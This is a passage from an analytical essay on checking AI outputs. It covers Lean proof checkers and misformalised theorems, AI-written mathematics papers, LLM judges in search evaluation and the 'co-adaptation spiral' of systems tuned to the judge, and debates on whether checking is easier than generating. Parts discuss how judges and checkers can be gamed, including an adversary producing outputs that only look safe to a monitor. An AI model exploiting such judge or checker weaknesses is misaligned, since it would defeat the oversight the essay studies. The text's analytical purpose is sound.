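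Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar limit for software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a compiler with hidden code that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the hidden code itself whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler. If a programmer deleted every trace of the hidden code from the compiler's source code, the existing compiler would still put it into the next version. Reading a proof checker's source code therefore cannot prove that the running program matches it.

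In the terms of Agrippa's trilemma, the fourth view stops at an assumption, but a modest one. Mathematicians already rely on the consistency of set theory, and a bad proof would be accepted only if several kernels from different teams all failed on it. This is much safer than assuming that a language model is a good judge of summaries.

### A true theorem that is not the one intended

The kernel can check only that the proof proves the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Most of the remaining risk is that the statement is wrong in this way.

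Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. Starting from 6, one could write it in either of these ways:

- For every even n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q with p + q = n.
- For every even n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0.

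In school arithmetic the two lines mean the same thing, but Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. This makes the second line easy to prove by choosing 3 and 3 every time. Karazoupis's statement relies on this trick, and all six kernel checks correctly accepted it, because the formal statement is true. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis went on to test, only the number 6 equals 3 + 3.

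Many misstatements are easier to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake would be noticed. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because it can still be proved.

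### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three contained a sign error, and none came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 manuscripts did.

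That fits what a proof checker should do, since a sign error in a formal proof would normally make it fail. But Xena warns against treating every paper with Lean code as correct, and proposes four questions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives them in brief:

1. Does the Lean statement say what the paper says?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean has actually checked it?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms its author admits to?
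4. Does a second kernel agree?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet worked through the list. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. It had published the code to accompany the papers, and Xena's impression is that some of the formal versions were unfinished.

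Even running the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a short formal statement with a paper easily, but this becomes hard when the statement depends on definitions that the standard library lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions its statement depends on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is fairly good evidence, because a random mistake in a definition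 would probably make such a precise theorem false. But the proof would not rule out a mistake like the one in the Goldbach example.

The website Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove.

A valid formal proof also does little to show that the written proof it accompanies is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so a reader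 who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have believed the written proof too.

Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. At one point the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the matching Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether blowup happens, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's intermediate results still has to check them.

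Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build Lean's mathematical library, worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a hasty effort is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

### A correct theorem about encryption

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Its AI had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice methods, and Lean had checked the proofs. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that the Lean check does not make every published claim equivalent to a formal one, and links to Anthropic's own list of places where the Lean versions differ from the papers.

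Most people wanted to know whether the encryption standards now in use were still safe, and no theorem in the collection showed this. The theorem about the new attack describes how the computation it needs grows as the problem gets larger. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers answered the question by finding that, at the sizes used in the American standards, the new attack takes vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

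To see how both can be true, suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |

The new attack is much better on large problems but much worse on small ones. If the standard uses size 256, it is as safe as before, at least until someone improves the attack.

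In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. The panel expected improvements to the attack in the near future but could not say whether they would threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, partly because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. Lean could check a formal statement about the computing resources a particular attack needs, but it could not be used to determine how likely a better attack was or what to do in the meantime.

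### Tests as judges of code

For computer programs, the usual fixed check is a test suite. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The suite is a partial specification, because it defines the correct result only for those inputs. If a suite tests a date converter on three dates, a program that just stores the three right answers will pass.

A proof can cover every input, but it establishes only the property that someone wrote down. The program that de Moura described as proved was a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing files. An AI system had converted it to Lean, and the converted version passed the library's test suite before the AI proved anything about it. In a later talk, *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and AI Collaboration*, de Moura (2026) showed the theorem, which is that compressing any data under one gigabyte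 and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is valuable because no test suite could try all such files. But a program that left every file unchanged in both steps would also satisfy the theorem, which sets no limit on the size of the compressed file.

Developers sometimes let the tests define the goal. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a Lean version of RealWorld, a sample blogging website that programmers rebuild in different languages. It half-jokingly defines a RealWorld implementation as any program that passes the two official test suites. The Lean version passes both, but the write-up calls it only "somewhat" ready for production.

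The maintainer of a shared program, who decides which changes to accept, would also ask whether other programmers can understand the new code, whether it repeats existing code, and whether it breaks a feature that nobody tested. Passing the tests doesn't answer any of these questions. A maintainer can turn some of them into further tests, such as a limit on running time, but it is hard to test whether a design will be easy to change next year.

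*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) gives a language model a set of outputs already labelled as right or wrong and has it write short Python programs to predict the labels. It then shows the model where these checks went wrong and has it revise them, ending with between one and six checks. When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks for programming problems, revision raised their F1 score from 47.4 to 79.6 out of 100. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the score was still 37.8 after revision.

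The finished checks are fixed programs that people can read, so they meet the fourth view's requirement. But they only approximate the labels, and a developer has to measure how well they do so, the same way as for any other fixed judge. For the programming problems, the labels came from the benchmark's own automatic evaluator, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the checks agreed with that evaluator.

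### What nobody can write down

The main objection to the fourth view is that most of what people want from a neural network cannot be stated formally. For example, nobody can write a theorem that is true exactly when a news summary is fair, and more computing power would not help.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the program, and the real world. Each can fail to match the next, and a proof that a program meets its specification rules out only one of these mismatches. Proofs about neural networks are also infeasible, according to the talk, because even a small model has billions of numerical settings.

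The talk also criticises proposals to prove that an AI system is safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Someone would then have to show that the model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". One such proposal, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, would require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A simulator has the same weakness, because it may apply the laws of mechanics to a bridge without error and still give the wrong answer if the ground is softer than its designers assumed.

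This objection is convincing for fairness and safety in general, but the method still applies to many other problems. It suits mathematics almost perfectly, as it does many parts of ordinary software, where a partial guarantee is still worth having. A compression library that never corrupts a file is useful even if another test has to measure how small the files get. The speaker, too, favours verification as one method among several, and likes the idea of using AI to write verified software.

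Supporters can also point out that formal proof leaves people less to check. They need to read only the statement and its definitions, which may be 5,600 lines instead of millions. They could try to delegate that reading too, by asking one language model to translate a request into a formal statement and another to confirm that the translation is faithful. But then the kernel would check only the proof, and the second model, which is learned, would itself need checking. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical texts faithfully in every case. A person who knows both Lean and the subject can often tell whether a particular translation is faithful by reading the statement.

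## Fifth view: people must remain the last check

Even a proof checker leaves people one job, reading the formal statement and deciding whether it matches what they meant. Supporters of the fifth view think nearly every kind of grading includes a job like this, and that no judge, adversary, jury or program can take it over.

Many supporters of this view study search engines, a field that has compared machine output with human verdicts since the 1960s. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the American standards agency NIST, makes this comparison. Competing systems search the same documents for the same questions. The organisers pool the top-ranked documents from each system, and the person who wrote each question marks which of them are relevant. Those marks become the answer key for scoring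 these systems and later ones. Researchers increasingly have a language model write the key instead, and supporters of the fifth view give four arguments against letting the model's key stand without a human check.

### What a score should measure

A search result is good if it helps the person who asked, so a model's verdict that a document is helpful is a prediction about a person. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, are mainly concerned that "LLMs are not people". Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, conclude that only people can supply the gold standard, the grades that all other grades must match. Defenders of a fixed judge agree that its verdicts are predictions about people, but they think a judge that has predicted people well can then replace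 them.

People also disagree with one another, but Faggioli and colleagues argue that these disagreements usually don't change which system ranks higher, whereas a model may be biased in the same direction every time. When they had GPT-3.5 regrade one TREC collection, its agreement with the official human grades was 0.26, where 0 is chance. Two sets of human grades had reached 0.52 in a similar study. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a consistent bias would still do more damage than scattered errors.

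Soboroff adds that no system can score higher than the answer key. Suppose a key is wrong about 10 of 100 documents. A perfect system would agree with it on 90, a system with 20 unrelated errors on about 74, and a system that copied the key's mistakes on all 100. The perfect system would therefore rank above the one with unrelated errors but below the one that copied the key. This limit matters most when a system shares the mistakes of whoever wrote the key, which is likely if both rely on the same language model.

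Soboroff accepts that a key written by people has the same limit. If a model notices an error that every human grader missed, the model is scored as wrong against the key. This weakens the case for treating people as the gold standard on questions of fact. It matters less when judging usefulness, because the person who asked the question is usually the best authority on whether the answer helped.

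### Choosing what to measure

Someone must decide what counts as good before a judge can score anything. Faggioli and colleagues give the example of a search for whether lemons cure cancer. They think a page claiming that lemons do should count as irrelevant, because it is on topic but very probably false. If the grading rules mentioned only the topic, a judge could agree perfectly with people who followed them, and no one could tell from its scores that the rules were bad.

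People often discover their criteria only while grading. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift" and found that some criteria depend on the particular outputs people see. A hospital might ask for accurate replies to patients and realise only after reading fifty of them that an accurate reply can be cruel. Criteria can also conflict. The University of Notre Dame's *Can we trust AI to judge?* mentions research with software engineers and AI practitioners in which empathy competed with efficiency. Even with a more accurate AI judge, the hospital would have to decide how much efficiency to give up for kinder replies.

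A model can still help. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira built a tool that uses one to suggest criteria and write checks for them, but users decide which criteria to keep. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that people must set and revise the standard, which is much less work than grading every output.

### The co-adaptation spiral

A judge that has passed a validation study may not stay reliable. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, point out that such a study tests the judge on existing systems, while researchers want it to recognise the best future systems. This problem had already appeared with images, when scores from the Inception network failed to track human opinion of diffusion models. Companies also change or retire their models, so the judge that passed may no longer be available.

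*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) argues that a judge's success can itself make the validation study obsolete. Developers can use a language-model judge to grade finished search systems, but they can also build it into a system, where it might reorder the results or select training data. Dietz describes a "co-adaptation spiral" with four steps:

1. Researchers compare the judge with people on current systems, which mostly don't contain such a judge. The grades agree, so researchers begin to rely on the judge.
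2. Developers find that building the judge into their systems improves them, and the practice spreads.
3. The new systems produce more of what the judge recognises as good. Its scores increasingly reflect how much a system has in common with the judge, and not how well it serves people.
4. Worse systems can now rank first, and companies and researchers adopt them.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that the rankings still look fine, so nobody notices the drift and more developers adopt the judge.

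This can happen without anyone cheating. Dietz stresses that the second step's improvements are real, because people who grade the results afterwards also prefer them. But by the third step, researchers can no longer use the old human grades to tell whether the judge is reliable. Those grades cover outputs from systems built without the judge, and a judge could match them all while ranking today's systems wrongly.

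Clarke and Dietz tested part of this argument on 75 systems from TREC's 2024 evaluation, where Upadhyay and colleagues had concluded that a language-model judge called Umbrela could replace human graders. Clarke and Dietz compared the ranking based on Umbrela's grades with the ranking based on human grades, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then simulated what would happen if every system used Umbrela's grades to reorder its results.

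| Systems compared | Tau for the original systems | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Reordering generally improved the results by human standards too, as expected from Dietz's second step. But twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Among the best five, tau fell to −0.40, which means that the human and Umbrela rankings put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders.

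The simulation is an extreme case, because each system used the same grades it was later scored on. People had also graded only 27 questions, so some of the disagreement among closely matched systems may be chance. The two rankings already agreed poorly about the best systems before the reordering. The experiment is therefore better evidence that scores become inflated than that the ranking of the best systems gets much worse.

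A real entry in the same evaluation shows that a system can benefit without the judge's actual grades. A team from Clarke's university, Waterloo, deliberately built a system around verdicts from GPT-4o, using a published prompt. Umbrela ranked it 5th, and people ranked it 28th. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system tuned to a judge scored nearly perfectly when parts of the evaluation leaked or a model could predict them. The last step of the spiral, in which a whole field adopts worse systems, remains a prediction.

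Dietz argues that a jury of judges, hidden labels or varied prompts would not stop the spiral, because developers can build any of these into a system as well, and the safeguard then no longer protects the evaluation. Human judgement is different because nobody can install it as a reusable component. The difference is not absolute, since developers do train reward models on past human choices, but a system cannot contain people's verdicts on outputs it hasn't produced yet.

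Dietz would keep the judges but involve people in every evaluation cycle. Researchers would collect fresh human grades on current systems, compare the judge's grades with them again, and test for new ways systems might imitate the judge. The judge should be independent of the systems it grades and answer narrow questions that people can inspect. It should also work from human-written material that a model could not guess. Dietz regards scores obtained outside these conditions as extrapolations.

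The 2025 paper proposes a yearly contest along these lines. Some teams would enter search systems, others would enter judges, and others would alter documents to try to fool both. People would grade the results, and researchers would use the best judge until the next contest.

### Someone must answer for the decision

The argument from accountability applies even to a very accurate judge. If a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may want an explanation or an appeal, and a model cannot take responsibility for the refusal.

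The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules will now start in December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into products.

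Apart from the biometric rule, the article requires that people be able to intervene but does not require them to check each output. A reviewer who approves everything adds little. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in a September 2026 report that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026) quotes the report in *Human rights in the loop* and adds that reviewers need the power to act on that view in the time available.

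Some financial regulators doubt that a human reviewer is the right solution. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. A bank can be liable for a decision that none of its employees reviewed. The argument from accountability therefore shows that a person or organisation must be responsible for the result, but it doesn't show that a person must check every case.

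### When a human check is unavoidable

Most supporters of the fifth view don't ask people to check everything. Their demands depend on what the grades are for:

| Situation | Who should check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or revising the criteria | People | No score can show that the criteria are right |
| Writing an answer key for rigorous comparisons | People | The key limits what researchers can measure |
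| Grading systems that contain the judge or a close relative | People | The judge would partly be grading itself |
| Relying on a judge after the systems or the judge have changed | People, on a fresh sample | The old validation study may not apply |
| Acting on a remote biometric match | Two people, with the legal exceptions | A mistaken match can harm someone |
| Testing early prototypes or labelling rough training data | A judge | Mistakes matter less at this stage |
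| Filling gaps in a key after training on human grades for the same questions | A judge | The judge knows more than the systems it grades |

Developers can sometimes leave people out of the first stage. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues describe how the design company Canva has a language model invent documents and search requests, so that each request has exactly one right answer from the start. Developers use these artificial searches to reject bad changes and then test the promising ones with real users, so people still make the last check, but on far fewer changes. The researchers argue that this is acceptable as long as both stages favor the same changes.

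Sampling needs more care. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that sends people only the cases where the judge has low confidence. Faggioli and colleagues suggest that people could start with the documents a model marks as relevant, since GPT-3.5 correctly rejected 90% of the irrelevant documents in one test. But it also rejected 53% of the relevant ones, which people would have missed if they had read only what it accepted. Newer judges may do much better, but people would need to sample the rejected documents to find out.

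### Cost, speed and volume

Human grading is slow and expensive. Faggioli and colleagues report that grading more than 86,000 documents for one early TREC evaluation took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. In 2023 they paid about one cent for each GPT-3.5 verdict, compared with 25 cents for a human verdict in a similar task. *QQJ* (2026) accepts human evaluation as the most reliable kind, but calls it impractical for large-scale testing and repeated rounds of development.

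The most serious version of this objection is that people may add cost without improving the results. When Upadhyay and colleagues had people work with Umbrela's help, the resulting rankings of systems matched fully human ones no better than Umbrela's own did. A reply based on Dietz's argument is that few of those systems contained a judge, so Umbrela's good record comes from the first step of the spiral and doesn't show that people will be unnecessary later.

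People can test a judge without reading every output, so volume is a smaller problem than speed. In the 2024 evaluation, people graded only 27 of the 301 questions, and statistical methods can reduce that number further. But a yearly contest is slow for developers who release new models every few months. The faster systems change, the sooner the last validation study goes out of date, so fast-changing fields have the greatest need for human checks and the most difficulty keeping them current.

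*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes a different division of labour. Experts list the pieces of information, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain, and a model searches the answers for them. For a question about a medicine, a pharmacist might list the safe dose and the drugs people must not take with it. The model could then look for both facts in 10,000 answers without adding to the pharmacist's work, which grows with the number of questions.

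This also avoids showing people the judge's verdict and asking whether they agree. People asked that way tend to approve the verdict without examining it closely. Where people do review a judge's verdicts, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest planting wrong ones to see whether the reviewers notice.

Nuggets protect an evaluation only if the systems can't predict them. Dietz acknowledges that people are finding it harder to write material a model can't guess. A system that can guess the pharmacist's list can include every item and still give the patient a confusing answer, and someone would have to read the answer to find out.

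## Is checking easier than producing?

Having one model grade another saves effort only if grading is easier than generating. If it is much easier, a small model can check a large one, and a person can check the small model, so few checkers are needed. If grading is as hard as generating, each judge has to be as capable as the model it grades, and adding more judges to check the judges doesn't help.

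### Verifier's law

Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Filling in a Sudoku grid takes many false starts, but checking a finished one is trivial. A team of engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, while any user can quickly tell whether it works. Questions in BrowseComp, a test for AI systems, may require searching hundreds of websites to answer, although a proposed answer is often quick to confirm.

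Wei doesn't think checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy to verify:

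1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. The checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, meets all five conditions. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 fit that forecast, since a proof checker meets most of the conditions.

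A neural network that grades summaries seems to meet most of them too. It returns a score in seconds, handles thousands of summaries at once and can rank them. But it may fail the fourth condition, and developers can find out only by comparing its scores with the real quality of the summaries. So verifier's law isn't evidence that a judge is reliable. Similarly, a user in the Instagram example can see that the photos load but not that the site leaks passwords.

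Wei adds that developers can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Anyone can grade a mathematics competition with an answer key, or check a program with a good set of tests. This is useful when one key can be used to grade many attempts, but somebody first has to solve the problems to write it.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a similar case from everyday life, observing that it is easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, and easier to choose a smartphone than to build one. Leike admits there are exceptions. The checker also has little to get wrong in both examples, because the rules of the game or the shopper's own taste largely decide the right answer.

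### What complexity theory implies

Complexity theory makes the Sudoku example precise. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions a computer can answer in a reasonable number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has evidence a computer can check in a reasonable number of steps.

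"Does this Sudoku puzzle have a solution?" is in NP, because a completed grid is evidence of this kind. For the usual 81-square grid, the checker confirms that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed digits are unchanged. Nobody knows a method for solving Sudoku puzzles that stays fast as the grid gets larger. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and if so, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

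Checking an answer can be vastly easier than producing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, while finding the pair is practically impossible. Much of the internet's security has depended on this difference.

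But the theory applies less well to a neural judge than these examples suggest. It describes a checker that follows an exact procedure, whereas a language model reading a Sudoku grid may overlook a repeated digit. It also guarantees short evidence only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of any comparably short evidence that works for every large puzzle that has no solution. The claim that a program has no security flaws is more like the second case, because finding one flaw disproves it but no example can prove it.

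The evidence must also come with the answer. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post about training AI on problems with checkable answers, considers competition problems whose answer is a short expression. Without an answer key, checking a bare answer such as "204" is almost as hard as solving the problem. The working that led to the answer helps a checker more.

### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people draw the wrong lesson from NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

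In Wentworth's counterexample, the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. For example, a program could search for an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture and stop when it finds one. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether that program halts.

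Several people replied that this compares two different jobs, because the generator can choose which program to write, while the checker has to handle every possible program. One person suggested a fairer example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Such a number is easy to make by multiplying two primes, but there is no known fast way to confirm from a large product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Another reply was that a generator that offers a program without a proof that it halts has done only half the work. Checking becomes easy if the generator also supplies that proof, or the two primes in the other example.

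*Rethinking Verifiability* derives a related asymmetry from the length of the programs involved. A generator needs to produce only some of the right answers, whereas a verifier has to recognise all of them. Anyone with a perfect verifier can build a generator by trying candidates until one passes, though this may take impossibly long. There is no general way to build a verifier from a generator, because a right answer may be one the generator would never produce. This matters in practice when a developer uses a model to grade answers unlike its own.

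### Asking for something easier to check

Paul Christiano, who helped devise the debate proposal, defended the optimistic view in a comment on Wentworth's post. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose halting is hard to establish and ask for another.

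Engineers already choose designs that are easier to check. One commenter mentioned websites that don't let users post HTML, the code of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. These sites offer a simpler formatting language instead, which makes harmful content much easier to rule out.

Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for an output that seems clearly fine to the checker, and perhaps to the person behind the checker, rather than submit a borderline case. Wentworth also argued that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating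 work to AI.

Each seems right about a different kind of checker. A checker that accepts only programs with no loops, no recursion and no calls to outside code will reject many good programs, but it will never accept one that runs forever, even from an adversary. In the terms used for prover-verifier games, it is sound but not complete, and asking for another program makes up for its strictness. A language-model judge that accepts whatever looks simple offers no such guarantee, so repeated requests may give a bad generator more chances to find a program that only looks simple.

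Christiano's other reply was to apply the idea twice. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and a second AI system can point it out. Christiano looked at results from a contest for writing C programs with concealed malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Someone can also demonstrate a real flaw by attacking the program.

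Wentworth doubted that this evidence counts for much, because people would mostly fail to notice the cases in which a correct accusation is hard to confirm. Jury trials, which Wentworth considers very unreliable, suggest that ordinary people often can't recognise a real hole in a lawyer's argument even when the other side points it out. Christiano suggested measuring how long people take to confirm a flaw, since one that takes a hundred hours would already count against the optimistic view. A third participant pointed out that fixing each flaw an AI system reports doesn't show that none are left, which is what the user wants to know.

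In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later described this as the main difference between his views and Christiano's. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate nearly any work, including work on making AI safe.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

The generation-verification gap is the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The Sudoku example shows the computational gap. The factual gap is the difference between picking a name from a list and remembering it unaided. The aesthetic gap is the difference between being able to admire Shakespeare and being able to write like him.

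To study the gap between checking and producing facts, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight small open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. They then tested whether each model could supply the cure, and whether it could accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to check the facts before it learned to produce them. At some stages, a model checked facts much better than chance while producing almost none of them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts sooner than the ability to check them.

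OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The questions covered share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither produce nor check facts that had very little coverage, could check but not produce those with more, and could do both for those with a great deal.

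This supports the optimistic view, but one result counts against it. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences to change a fact, the models began to produce the new answer and almost never produced the old one, but they accepted both when asked to check. No training sentence had said that the old answer was now wrong, and news reports often don't say so either. A judge might therefore approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

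### Judging problems that the judge can't solve

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested the gap on harder questions. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions that it got right only sometimes, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs in similar styles, which stopped judges from relying on differences in style. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, and changing sides counted as a mistake. The researchers also had four of the models solve the questions themselves:

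| Model | All questions: solves / judges | Mathematics: solves / judges | Coding: solves / judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% / 57% | 63% / 70% | 67% / 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

Overall, the models were hardly better at judging than at solving. Judging should have been much easier, because there were only two answers to choose from and a judge that picked one at random and stuck to it would have scored 50%. Every model judged mathematics better than it solved it and judged code worse than it wrote it, although there were only 56 mathematics questions and 42 coding questions.

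JudgeBench is now mostly of historical interest. In a 2025 revision, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. It scored 81% overall and 100% on coding, so the weakness on code was not permanent. Its lowest score was 68%, on knowledge questions, where long reasoning may help less if the judge doesn't know the fact. Newer models have long since overtaken o3-mini.

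The same benchmark gives some evidence that a weaker model can judge a stronger one. A reward model built on the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, while the original Llama model scored 41%. GPT-4o, which had written the answers, scored 57%. But GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen questions on which it was unreliable. When they built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%.

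In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models grade one another on more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Better solvers were generally better judges, and the relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, a more capable judge was hardly better than a weak one.

Judges accepted correct answers more reliably on easier problems. They often worked out their own answer to compare with the one they were grading, and if theirs was wrong, they could reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

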